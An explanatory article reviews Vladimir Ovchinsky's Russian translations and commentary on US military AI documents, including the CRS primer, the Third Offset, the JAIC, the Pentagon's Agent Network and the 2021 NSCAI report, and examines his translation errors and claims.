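# Vladimir Ovchinsky's reviews of Pentagon AI doctrine and US national security reports on AI

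## Who the reviewers are and how they work

Vladimir Ovchinsky is a Russian criminologist and retired police major general who publishes Russian-language reviews of American documents on military artificial intelligence. He wrote some of the reviews with Elena Larina. In a typical review, the reviewer translates or summarizes a foreign document and adds emphasis, comments or conclusions.

Ovchinsky reviews Pentagon programmes from the Third Offset strategy of 2014 to the AI projects of 2026. The Third Offset was an attempt to regain a military lead over Russia and China through new technology. He also reviews the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI; the US Congress created the commission. His other sources are long articles from American newspapers and briefings from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes for members of Congress. He keeps a blog on the site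 of Zavtra, a Russian nationalist newspaper, so his posts there are for the paper's general readers rather than defence specialists.

### The reviewers

Ovchinsky came to the subject from policing. He was born in Moscow in 1955 and graduated from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He spent ten years in the Moscow regional police, then six in the ministry's research institute. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and headed the Russian bureau of Interpol for the next two years. He then worked as a journalist at the weekly *Moskovskiye Novosti* and spent a year as vice-president of SUAL, an aluminium company, before becoming adviser to the chairman of the Constitutional Court in 2004.

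He left that post in March 2011 after a public quarrel over criminal law. The Moscow Times' *Critical Court Aide Resigns* (2011) reported that he had gone on radio and television to attack Kremlin-backed amendments that softened punishments, arguing that they would let people guilty of serious crimes, including torture, avoid jail. The court announced that he had quit after a telephone conversation with its chairman, Valery Zorkin. He has moved among senior officials for most of his life, but the episode is a reason not to treat him as a mouthpiece, since he contradicted the Kremlin in public and lost his job over it.

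He has also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. He belongs to the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy, a Moscow association of foreign-policy experts, and to the Izborsky Club, a group of nationalist and conservative thinkers. These memberships connect him to the Russian debate on strategy, but they do not make his blog posts official government positions.

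Larina's share of the work has to be judged from the byline of each text. Ovchinsky alone signed the Zavtra posts on AI dated 31 July, 9 September, 26 September, 4 October, 28 October and 20 November 2026, so they are not evidence of Larina's views.

Zavtra's own labels are less helpful than the bylines for telling who wrote a text. The site files some of the posts under a community called "Translations", including *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* (Ovchinsky, 2026), on a *New York Times* report about China's AI campaign, and *ИИ и сознание* (Ovchinsky, 2026), on a *Popular Mechanics* article about consciousness. But *Революция ИИ* (Ovchinsky, 2026) appears under the heading "author's blog", although it is also mostly translation, from a *New York Times* survey of the data-centre boom. The post on the CRS briefing has the same heading. A reader who relied on the heading would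 credit Ovchinsky with several thousand words by American reporters.

### The CRS briefing of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the CRS issued a new edition of a short primer on emerging military technologies. A week later Zavtra published a Russian version, *Важнейшие технологии для обороны и разведки* ("The most important technologies for defence and intelligence"; Ovchinsky, 2026).

Ovchinsky himself chose the document he presented to his readers, a modest two-page orientation for legislators rather than a Pentagon plan. The CRS updates this primer every year or so, and Sayler's *Defense Primer* (2024) is at least the ninth revision of a paper first published in February 2019. The primer does not set policy. Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), which discusses the January 2026 edition, notes that such primers exist to inform lawmakers,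 not to sell programmes.

The post opens with one line in italics giving the CRS's name, the date and the title, followed by a quotation mark and the translation. The translation lists the same six technologies as the English, in the same order: artificial intelligence, lethal autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons, biotechnology and quantum technology. The sections on AI, autonomous weapons and hypersonic weapons reproduce the CRS argument almost sentence by sentence.

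That argument is cautious. The CRS distinguishes narrow AI, which performs only the task it was trained for, from general AI, which would handle a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, which could exceed human cognition across most tasks. Narrow AI is already entering intelligence work, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and vehicles. It can react faster than systems that wait for an operator, handle growing volumes of data, and let drones coordinate in swarms that overwhelm a defence. It can also carry bias from its training data into military use.

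The primer says that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without manual human control, are useful where communications fail, but that senior officers have ethical objections to them. It notes that no domestic or international law prohibits their development, and that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs how the department develops and fields them. On hypersonic missiles, it reports that some analysts fear short flight times and unpredictable paths will lead to miscalculation, while others see little change because Russia and China can already overwhelm American missile defences with salvos of intercontinental missiles. The Russian text keeps both views.

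Comparing Ovchinsky's Russian text with the 2024 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* does not reliably show what he cut, because the CRS revised the primer over the next two years. For example, the 2024 edition begins by citing the 2022 National Defense Strategy, and the Russian has no such reference. The reference is also missing from the opening of the new edition, which Targeted News Service reproduced on 14 November 2026, so its absence from the Russian is not evidence that Ovchinsky cut it. Two summaries of 2026 editions help with other passages, one in Army Recognition and one by Chomsky in *Congressional Research Service reviews emerging defence technologies and implications for US security*.

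| Passage | English, November 2024 | Russian, November 2026 | Probable source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who singles out the technologies | The 2022 National Defense Strategy and senior officials | Senior officials | The CRS, as Targeted News Service confirms |
| Guidance on military AI | A Pentagon strategy and a separate national-security framework | The Pentagon strategy | Probably the CRS; Army Recognition mentions only Pentagon guidance in January |
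| Uses of narrow AI | Intelligence and surveillance come first | Workflow optimisation comes first | Probably the CRS |
| China's hypersonic weapons | Glide vehicle in service, cruise missile possible in 2025 | Both in service | Probably the CRS |
| States that want a ban on autonomous weapons | Approximately 30 | More than 30 | Open; Chomsky has "around 30" |

None of these differences is good evidence that Ovchinsky selected material for political reasons. He kept the statement that the United States has no operational hypersonic weapon while Russia does, which would please patriotic readers. But he also kept the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and General Paul Selva's objection to letting robots decide whether to take a human life, which make the American military look more restrained.

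The CRS writes of a "disruptive impact" on national security, but the Russian version describes an impact of the greatest importance, and the headline uses the same adjective. The English text of November 2026 still said "disruptive", so the change happened in translation. It matters because a disruptive technology may upset the position of the country that worries about it, while "most important" sounds like a ranking of priorities. The subtitle then credits that ranking to the CRS, which had only reported what officials said.

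### One remark and one missing word

The November post puts its section headings, which follow the CRS's own, in bold italics. In the sections on AI, autonomous weapons and hypersonic weapons, no sentence of the translation has extra emphasis, and only one remark is signed "В.О.", for Vladimir Ovchinsky. It appears in brackets after the statement that certain kinds of AI do not exist and may never exist, and translates as "these questions are under discussion in the United States."

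The remark is fair and more up to date than the passage it interrupts, whose denial goes back at least to the 2024 edition. Ovchinsky had covered the dispute two months earlier in *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (Ovchinsky, 2026), a post based on a *Washington Post* article. It reports OpenAI president Greg Brockman's statement that the company's Astra model meets the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also reports that some industry leaders agree that existing systems have reached that level, while others think it is far off or find the concept useless. The November remark presents the question as open but doesn't show which side Ovchinsky takes.

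The Russian version of the sentence he attached it to is wrong because it omits the word "general". The 2024 English reads, "General AI systems and artificial superintelligence do not yet—and may never—exist," while the Russian has "AI systems and artificial superintelligence". The CRS therefore appears to tell Congress that artificial intelligence does not exist, one paragraph before it describes the armed forces using AI.

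The same word is missing a few lines earlier. In the English, general AI systems "would be capable" of a broad range of tasks, but in the Russian, "AI systems" are capable of them. The translation therefore attributes these broad abilities to current AI and then denies that AI exists. A careful reader can work out the intended meaning from the list of three categories just above, which includes artificial general intelligence, but not from the sentence alone.

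It is very unlikely that the CRS itself dropped the word in the new edition. The passage makes sense only if the missing systems are general ones, and Army Recognition's summary of the January edition describes narrow AI as in use and AGI as hypothetical.

Other errors suggest how the word got lost. The CRS says that Russia fielded its first "HCM" (hypersonic cruise missile), the Tsirkon, in 2023. The Russian text translates the full term correctly where the primer defines it, but it translates the abbreviation as a hypersonic *shaped-charge* missile system, which makes no sense in context. "HGV", for hypersonic glide vehicle, becomes a "combat vehicle". "LAWS", for lethal autonomous weapon systems, becomes "systems for the automatic use of weapons", which blurs a key distinction, since an automatic weapon need not choose its own target. A retired general writing for Russians about a famous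 Russian missile is unlikely to have written the phrase about the Tsirkon himself. The most likely explanation is that a machine translated the text and mishandled the abbreviations, and nobody corrected them. If the 2026 primer wrote "AGI" where the older one had "general AI", the lost word fits this pattern, because the post's Russian abbreviations for AGI and plain AI differ by a single letter.

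A translated sentence in these reviews is evidence of what the American source says, if it matches the English original, but not of Ovchinsky's own opinion, even when it appears under his name and photograph. A remark marked with his initials is good evidence of his opinion. His choice of document shows little more than what he thought worth his readers' time.

Italics in the posts are weak evidence of Ovchinsky's views, because an editor may have added them. The July post italicises an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold by the end of 2028, and the post on China italicises Xi Jinping's praise of his country's ability to set a course and keep to it. The China post also went up with a stray prompt from the site's software, "double click to edit the image", which suggests light editing and makes it slightly more likely that the italics are Ovchinsky's. Even if they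 are, he may have italicised a passage because it alarmed him, not because he agreed with it.

### A newspaper essay under a Russian byline

The rule is harder to apply to the post of 28 October 2026, *ИИ с думой о будущем* (Ovchinsky, 2026), because its source is an opinion piece. The post translates Linda Kinstler's New York Times essay *How Silicon Valley Stole the Future* (2026). Kinstler argues that technology companies now compete above all for the right to predict the future. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promises freedom for individuals if his company's principles prevail, Sam Altman of OpenAI offers the UN Security Council a choice between shared progress and lost control, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asks for a delay of a year or two. Kinstler writes that each presents AI as inevitable and claims to know what it will bring.

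The objection to this rests on the idea, which Kinstler takes from the philosopher Jonathan White, that an open future is a resource for democracy because people who cannot imagine an alternative cannot fight for one. The abolitionists, for example, needed to believe in a world without slavery. The essay then goes back to the Cold War, when Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at the RAND Corporation to prepare the US Air Force for a possible thermonuclear war. In 1964 a commission under the sociologist Daniel Bell tried to picture the year 2000. Kinstler argues that such forecasting calmed people in a frightened period but also narrowed the political choices they could see.

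Ovchinsky wrote very little of the post. It opens with a statement that AI will change the world and a question about whether its makers will also control our imagination. Both sentences are translated from the newspaper's subheading, but they have no quotation marks, so a reader may take them for Ovchinsky's own introduction. Ovchinsky or an editor added the Russian subtitle, a question about whether the future can be handed over to Silicon Valley. It is milder than the American headline, in which the future has already been stolen. The asterisks after the names of *The New York Times*, Meta and the Carnegie Corporation are also Russian additions. They are probably legal notices that Russian outlets must attach to organisations on state lists, and so not evidence of his opinion.

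Most of the translation then runs on without quotation marks, and American opinions begin to look like Russian ones. Kinstler's gibe at the gerontocrats who govern America would pass for Zavtra's own polemic. A few paragraphs later, the text describes millions of people gaining a new kind of freedom when the Soviet Union collapsed, which is unlikely to be the editorial view of a Russian nationalist newspaper. The Russian version also adds "told me" to the historian Nils Gilman's remark that people felt their possibilities shrinking, although Gilman was talking to Kinstler.

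## Reviews of Pentagon programmes, from the Third Offset to AI agents

Ovchinsky and Larina wrote about the Third Offset strategy in 2015, when the Pentagon had explained very little of it, and filled the gaps with their own theory. Ovchinsky's posts of June and July 2026 follow their American sources much more closely and cover more concrete subjects, such as missile stocks and software that suggests targets.

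### The Third Offset strategy

An offset strategy tries to cancel an opponent's advantage by moving the competition to an area where one is stronger. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces. From about 1975 it turned to precision-guided weapons, stealth and networks. By 2014 Russia and China were developing precision missiles and stealth fighters of their own, so Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel and his deputy, Robert Work, announced a third offset.

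No single official document sets out the strategy. Vladimir Bartenev, who teaches world politics at Moscow State University, pieced it together from speeches, budgets and a Senate hearing in *США в поисках новых технологических основ военного превосходства* ("The US quest for new technological foundations of military superiority", 2016). He lists five technologies that Work named in November 2015:

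- learning systems that give early warning and help to counter missiles and cyberattacks
- software that helps people make decisions
- wearable electronics for soldiers
- joint operations by crewed and uncrewed machines, including swarms under a single operator
- semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under electronic attack

The funding is less clear. Work told a conference in late 2015 to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for war games, experiments and demonstrations, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. Bartenev writes that a few months later the Pentagon announced $3.5 billion for 2017, out of a total of $18 billion. Work's estimate is much closer to the total, so he may have meant several years of spending. The Pentagon linked only $1.1 billion of the 2017 money to named bodies. Most of that, $902 million, was for the Strategic Capabilities Office,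 which looks for new uses for existing weapons. American analysts had to guess where the other $2.4 billion would go.

Work doubted that the lead would last. He said the Pentagon knew in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could not follow, but now commercial companies were driving AI and robotics, and software crosses borders easily. He compared this to the years between the world wars, when several powers had radios, tanks and aircraft and Germany gained most by combining them. Breaking Defense reported that he could accept "fast followers" as long as the United States was "a fast leader". He also feared that authoritarian states would hand more decisions to machines, whereas the American military wanted only humans to decide on lethal force.

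The stated aim was deterrence. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, Eliason (2017) asked whether the Pentagon intended to restore conventional deterrence or do something more, and Work answered that it wanted to re-establish its "overall deterrent position". The method was deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail rather than threatening to punish it afterwards. In a speech that Bartenev cites, Work said that such a force also has the best chance of winning if deterrence fails. The strategy therefore pursues superiority for the sake of deterrence. The same drones and missiles would serve either purpose, so a Russian planner would find it hard to judge American intentions from the weapons alone.

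### Larina and Ovchinsky's theory of a secret weapon

The joint article, *Новая военная стратегия США и поведенческие войны* ("The new US military strategy and behavioural wars"; Larina and Ovchinsky, 2015), appeared in a yearbook of MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. The byline lists Larina as general director of the company Personalinvest and Ovchinsky as an adviser to the interior minister, so he was in government service when he wrote it, although the article is not presented as the ministry's position. Most of the text is argument rather than translation, which makes it better evidence of their opinions than the Zavtra posts.

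Larina and Ovchinsky worked from the 2015 National Security Strategy, an army operating concept, a speech by Hagel, and an address to technology executives by his successor, Ashton Carter. The American material is hard to check because their notes for the National Security Strategy and the army concept cite a collection they edited themselves, and the bibliography has no entry for Carter's address. They also call the programme the "Third Defense Innovation Initiative", which conflates the Third Offset with the Defense Innovation Initiative. The Pentagon launched the latter in November 2014 as the basis for the Third Offset, as Kokoshin, Bartenev and Veselov explain in *Launching a Revolution in Military Affairs in the Age of Austerity*.

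They kept the passages in these documents on American leadership, partnership between government and business, and staying ahead of every possible opponent. They describe Washington's aim as global dominance and "worldwide diktat". They also say that the National Security Strategy names Russia as the West's main enemy. The sentence they quote in support mentions punishing Russia and countering its aggression, then lists the campaign against Islamic State, the fight against Ebola, the control of nuclear materials and the reduction of carbon emissions. It doesn't identify Russia as the main enemy.

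In the article's most aggressive line, which they attribute to Hagel, the Pentagon takes on the task of destroying and suppressing threats before they develop. If the translation is accurate, this goes well beyond deterrence. Work's account of the strategy in Breaking Defense has nothing like it.

Larina and Ovchinsky then move from reporting to conjecture, and they say so. Carter, in their account, asked for a weapons system that no other country could copy, then refused to tell journalists what it was. They suggest that he meant behavioural weapons, which would use large collections of data to steer the habits of whole populations without their noticing. They offer five kinds of evidence:

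- a huge data centre that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, had built in Utah
- a network linking American and British supercomputers
- research grants for AI that finds patterns in very large datasets
- the American government's legal access to data held by companies
- conferences where officials met researchers such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, a book on influencing choices without compulsion

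All of this is compatible with ordinary intelligence work, and some of it is plainly wrong. They write that the Utah centre can hold one yottabyte and that the world's annual internet traffic is nearly one zettabyte, then conclude that the centre could store fifteen years of traffic. A yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes, so by their figures the centre could store about a thousand years of traffic.

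A deeper problem is that they count both missing evidence and denial in favour of the theory, which makes it hard to see what could count against it. They concede that the files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden contain nothing about controlling group behaviour, but suggest that the NSA used the scandal as cover for work on it. They also report a widespread belief that leading American media have been tacitly advised to discredit anyone who raises the subject.

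Work's public remarks also fit the theory badly. The theory depends on a weapon that nobody can copy, but Work expected Russia and China to copy much of the Third Offset because its technologies came from the commercial market. In fairness to Larina and Ovchinsky, Work gave his fullest explanations only at the end of 2015, and Bartenev recalls that for almost a year there was more rumour than information about the strategy.

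Their advice to Russia follows from the theory rather than from the Pentagon's list of technologies. They want technological confrontation, information conflict, behavioural operations and political subversion to count as war, and accept that this would require work in international law. They also call for urgent high-technology countermeasures, backed by money and new legislation, to keep Russia from falling under unseen outside control. They do not say what these countermeasures would be or propose a way to match American drones or battlefield AI.

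### Bartenev's more sceptical reading

Bartenev, writing a year later, saw a less coherent programme. The official lists of priorities were inconsistent. In early 2015 Carter named hypersonic weapons, new aircraft, railguns and powerful lasers, but a year later he named cyber, space, electronic warfare, biotechnology and AI. It seemed to Bartenev that "Third Offset" was a catchy label for justifying almost any spending when budgets were tight.

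He also doubted that the strategy would survive a change of president. It depended heavily on Carter and Work, while the heads of the armed services wanted more troops and more of the weapons they already had. Carter had to send the navy secretary, Ray Mabus, a stern letter about his priorities. The Strategic Capabilities Office's budget was due to fall from $902 million in 2017 to $59 million by 2021. Some American experts thought Work had chosen the wrong technologies. Daniel Gouré of the Lexington Institute, for instance, preferred lasers and railguns, and saw no proof that the United States led in robotics or information technology.

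Bartenev accepts that the main purpose was to deter Russia and China, chiefly China. But he suspects that the talk of astonishing secret weapons was partly a deception, meant to draw both countries into an arms race that would weaken them from within. He believes the "Star Wars" missile defence programme helped to exhaust the Soviet Union in the same way. In his abstract he calls this deception highly probable, but in his conclusion he writes only that one may suppose it. The more cautious wording fits his evidence better, because he relies on the historical analogy and cites no American document that describes such a plan.

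Larina and Ovchinsky took Carter's refusal to answer questions as a sign of a real secret weapon and urged Russia to spend money quickly in response. If Bartenev is right, the Pentagon hoped for this kind of reaction.

### The Joint AI Center

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to create a central organisation for AI and machine learning. GovAI's *JAIC* traces the Joint AI Center to that recommendation. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, established the centre by memorandum on 27 June 2018. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told the Senate that the centre was the focal point of the Pentagon's AI strategy, according to Air University's *DOD's Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Outlined Before Senate*.

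The main job of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was to coordinate the Pentagon's AI work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) records that the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI rose from just over $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, and that the department reportedly had more than 600 active projects. The JAIC could oversee nearly all of this work. But the services kept authority over projects costing less than $15 million, and the centre reported to the department's chief information officer, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). Its early projects included disaster relief and the recovery of missing personnel, which Defense Daily's *Lead Official Details Mission Of Pentagon’s New AI Center* describes as a test of object recognition and large-scale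 data analysis.

General Shanahan said the centre needed more staff, new powers to buy technology and access to cloud computing, but a big Pentagon cloud contract was running months late. Breaking Defense also covered a RAND Corporation report, commissioned by the centre, that recommended giving the centre more influence over the services' budgets. AI work was so scattered that nobody was sure how much of it Congress had just funded.

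American politicians spoke of the centre more as a means of superiority than of deterrence. At a hearing in March 2019, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States had to stay ahead in AI and other technologies to "maintain or regain a warfighting advantage" over Russia and China. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), also shows officials speaking candidly about the technology's faults. Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described how a small sticker made an AI system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and warned that an enemy could exploit such errors.

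Larina and Ovchinsky's article came out three years before the JAIC opened, so readers cannot infer from it how they would have interpreted the centre. But the JAIC had to argue for staff and cloud storage, which fits poorly with their picture of an American data system in its final stage of construction.

### Munitions and drones after the Iran war

On 20 June 2026, when the Pentagon had just fought Iran, Ovchinsky posted *Трамп и Пентагон готовятся к будущим войнам* ("Trump and the Pentagon are preparing for future wars"; Ovchinsky, 2026). The post credits CNN for much of its first half. It reports that on 11 June President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the government direct industry, to increase munitions production. It also reports that three days later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, denied that there was any shortage and accused the media of inventing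 one.

The heaviest emphasis, in bold italics, is on signs of American weakness. One emphasised passage is an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the United States had used at least 45% of its precision missiles and about half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors. "Precision missiles" may be a mistranslation of the Precision Strike Missile, a particular US Army weapon. If so, the Russian version greatly exaggerates the loss. Another emphasised passage is a forecast by Mark Cancian, a retired marine colonel, that refilling the stocks would take one to four years and expanding them several more.

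Every army prepares for future wars by replacing the missiles it has fired, so the order is not evidence that Washington has chosen its next target, despite the impression the headline gives. Cancian was worried about a period of vulnerability in the western Pacific, where the likely opponent is China.

AI comes up in the second half, in a talk by Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology. Jewell admired how quickly Ukraine had built a drone industry and said the United States had to learn to do the same. He still wanted expensive weapons, but thought hundreds or thousands of AI-guided drones could also produce a superior effect. People steer most of Ukraine's drones by hand, and he saw AI control or assistance as the natural next step. Ovchinsky included the praise for Ukrainian industry even though readers of Zavtra would hardly want to hear it.

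The post's other innovations are more modest. The Pentagon had offered companies free licences for about 500 of its patents, and companies had signed out 14 of them for commercial use by mid-June. Marines in the Pacific had made shaped charges with materials such as plastic bottles, coconut shells and volcanic rock. The post has no signed comment from Ovchinsky on any of this, so the clearest sign of a Russian interpretation is the headline, which he or an editor may have written.

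### War Force and the Agent Network

The title of the next post, *Пентагон в сетях ИИ* (Ovchinsky, 3 July 2026), is a pun that can mean either "The Pentagon in AI networks" or "The Pentagon caught in the nets of AI".

The post begins with War Force, a campaign to recruit hundreds of young programmers for two years to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. It is part of Tech Force, a wider federal programme that began in December 2025, after the Trump administration had dismissed thousands of government technologists. Ovchinsky draws on the American publication Defense One and keeps the unflattering detail about the dismissals.

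The translation describes the recruits as engineers "stationed at forward positions", which makes their jobs sound closer to combat than they are. Most of the jobs are in Washington. The original English was almost certainly "forward deployed engineers", the technology industry's term for programmers who work alongside a customer.

The Agent Network is more consequential. According to the post, the Pentagon announced on 28 June that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would continuously scan its intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders possible targets within seconds. Lumbra and Palantir are the main contractors for the project, one of seven that the Pentagon introduced in January 2026 with a new AI strategy. George Dougherty, a retired air force colonel, says in the post that the project's main benefit is scale, because software can assess many possible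 targets at once, while human analysts would soon be overwhelmed.

Whether the network is an autonomous weapon depends on who decides to attack. The Pentagon's press release says that the network does not select or strike targets automatically and that commanders keep control of every decision. Ovchinsky's post reproduces that assurance in full.

It also includes sceptical views. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, and so will make mistakes when a task demands more. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can work through more intermediate steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. A defence intelligence official says that keeping track of how well every agent performs is a serious challenge.

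Ilya Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, thinks the promised speed is realistic but worries about confident agents working without supervision. In the Russian text, his warning ends with the absence of a person responsible for "this telephone call", though he presumably meant "call" in the sense of a decision. The error spoils the post's clearest statement of why human responsibility matters in targeting.

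### Deterrence or attack

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he hoped to win a battle before it began and that the goal was to use AI for deterrence. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported the whole remark but included only the part about winning in its headline. Hegseth put more weight on killing power, saying in September that future war would rely on AI and autonomy and that his main priority was to make American forces more lethal, according to Russia's Agency of Political News.

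Neither these statements nor the American materials in Ovchinsky's two summer posts announce a plan to attack Russia. The June headline suggests preparation for war, while the July post gives both the Pentagon's promise of human control and the case against trusting it. The 2015 article is the outlier, because it places a programme that the Pentagon presented as deterrence within a covert campaign for domination.

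A promise of human control may still mean little in practice. The Agency of Political News also relayed a *Defense News* report that AI is making the time between finding a target and striking it so short that it is becoming hard to tell whether the operator really made a decision. This is a more immediate danger to a Russian commander facing the Agent Network than a secret American plan, because a mistaken recommendation could lead to a strike before anyone had time to question it.

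## The review of the 2021 National Security Commission report

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its final report to Congress and the White House in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission. His deputy was Robert Work, who had helped launch the Third Offset strategy. The commission advised the government to buy more AI, and its 15 members included executives and scientists from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, companies that hoped to supply it.

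Russian-language searches for Ovchinsky and Larina's surnames with the commission's name, "Schmidt's report" and the year did not find their review, though it may still exist. Without the text, we can't fairly say which chapters they chose, what intention they saw behind the report or what they advised Russia to do. Their 2015 article and Ovchinsky's 2026 posts show how they have treated similar subjects, but aren't evidence of what the review said.

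### An American fear of falling behind

Schmidt and Work wrote in the commission's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

The executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from two convictions. The first is that AI will change every civilian and military field, because a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in any of them. The second is that the technological lead behind American power is under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commission thought China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work already considered China an equal in many areas and the leader in some applications.

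Russia has a smaller part than China. The executive summary names both as sources of cyberattacks and disinformation, but Schmidt and Work's letter doesn't mention Russia. Only China appears as a country that could take the lead, which suggests that Russia is a lesser rival, though neither text states this.

NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* listed five dangers: AI-assisted propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-assisted biotechnology. AI could let propagandists tailor a separate message to each of a million people, based on their digital life, emotional state and social network, rather than sending them all the same one as in the twentieth century. The commission feared that adversaries would learn to manipulate beliefs and behaviour "in undetectable ways".

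This closely resembles the behavioural weapon that Larina and Ovchinsky described in 2015, except that Americans are the victims. It lends some support to their view that such a weapon is plausible, but not to their suggestion that the United States was building one, because everything the commission proposed against this threat was defensive. It wanted a 24-hour centre to counter foreign disinformation, research on detecting fake images and video, and limits on hostile buyers' access to Americans' data. The commission's detailed description of the weapon might suggest that the United States could build one, but China, Russia and many advertising companies could be suspected on the same grounds.

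### Deadlines and money

The commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. According to NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, being AI-ready includes basic digital literacy for troops and access to the infrastructure and software they need. The commission also wanted faster purchasing and the retirement of weapons unsuited to warfare with AI. Its other main recommendations covered research, industry and government.

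| Area | Recommendation | Figure or date |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian research | Double federal non-defence spending on AI research every year | $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Research institutes | Expand the network of National AI Research Institutes | Three times as many |
| Chips | Rebuild domestic production | Perhaps $35 billion in federal money |
| Lead over China in chips | Keep ahead in the most advanced microelectronics | At least two generations |
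| Leadership | Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president | No date in the summary |
| Staff | Found a Digital Service Academy and a civilian digital reserve | No date in the summary |

The research target implies a 32-fold increase in funding, from about $1 billion to $32 billion through five annual doublings. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for federal AI research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the following years. Their precedent was Eisenhower's interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars.

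The commission argued for spending on chips partly because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. A recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and the commission expected a deliberate blockage to cost far more. It also wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

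Congress and the president were free to ignore these recommendations. The commission also had a reason to dwell on the danger, because it was asking for so much money. Its report is therefore good evidence of what influential Americans wanted in 2021, but weaker evidence of what the Pentagon could do or had decided to do.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission defended autonomous weapons on condition that a human authorises their use. But NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* does not require that person to approve every step. Once a commander has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone. A weapon that spends a long time over a city, where conditions change quickly, needs renewed approval more often than one under the sea or in space.

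The commission argued that requiring approval of every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm to bystanders. This is a reasonable point about precision, but "a group of targets" could be any size. A commander who approves a long list compiled by software has authorised the attack in the commission's sense, perhaps without having judged any of the targets.

The commission trusted the Pentagon's safeguards. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The commission saw little evidence that Russia or China had equally strict procedures. It pointed out that Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and that China was exporting armed drones such as the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

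The evidence from Syria is of some value, though an advertisement proves little about how a drone behaves. The commission also noted that neither country had published anything like the Pentagon directive. That is weak evidence about their internal rules, as the commission partly conceded when it called these processes secret, "if they exist at all."

It opposed a global ban for several reasons:

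- States had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside weapons, which no government was likely to allow.
- Promises from Russia and China would probably be empty, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law.
- A treaty could divide American allies and make it harder for their forces to work together.

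The commission was open to narrower agreements that states could verify, and wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to work on ways to verify them.

The commission was much stricter about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise their use, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Existing American policy already required an explicit order from the president. The commission still saw a role for AI in early warning, where software could compare readings from several sensors and filter out false alarms.

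The commission was unsure whether Moscow shared its concern about automating the authorisation of nuclear launches, and cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to do this. If Russia and China both refused to commit to keeping that decision with humans, the commission recommended that Washington organise an international campaign to condemn them.

NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still ease a "prisoner's dilemma". The term doesn't quite fit, because in a true prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, which makes an unverifiable promise useless. The commission was describing an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the others to show it too. If trust without inspection can work for nuclear launch, the lack of inspection is not by itself enough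 reason to reject a ban on autonomous weapons. The practical difference is that a ban, unlike the nuclear promise, would have required the United States to give up weapons it wanted.

The chapter also proposes cooperation with Russia and China. The commission wanted to discuss AI and the risk of accidental escalation in an existing Russian-American dialogue on strategic security, and to create a similar dialogue with China. It also raised the possibility of sharing technical safeguards against the spread of autonomous weapons with both countries. A Russian account would have to omit these proposals to present the report purely as a plan against Russia.

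### The commission's critics

Just before the final version came out, Michael Klare (2021) put the danger of escalation first in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. He described a two-year effort to bring AI rapidly into American military operations as part of a contest, presumably with China and Russia.

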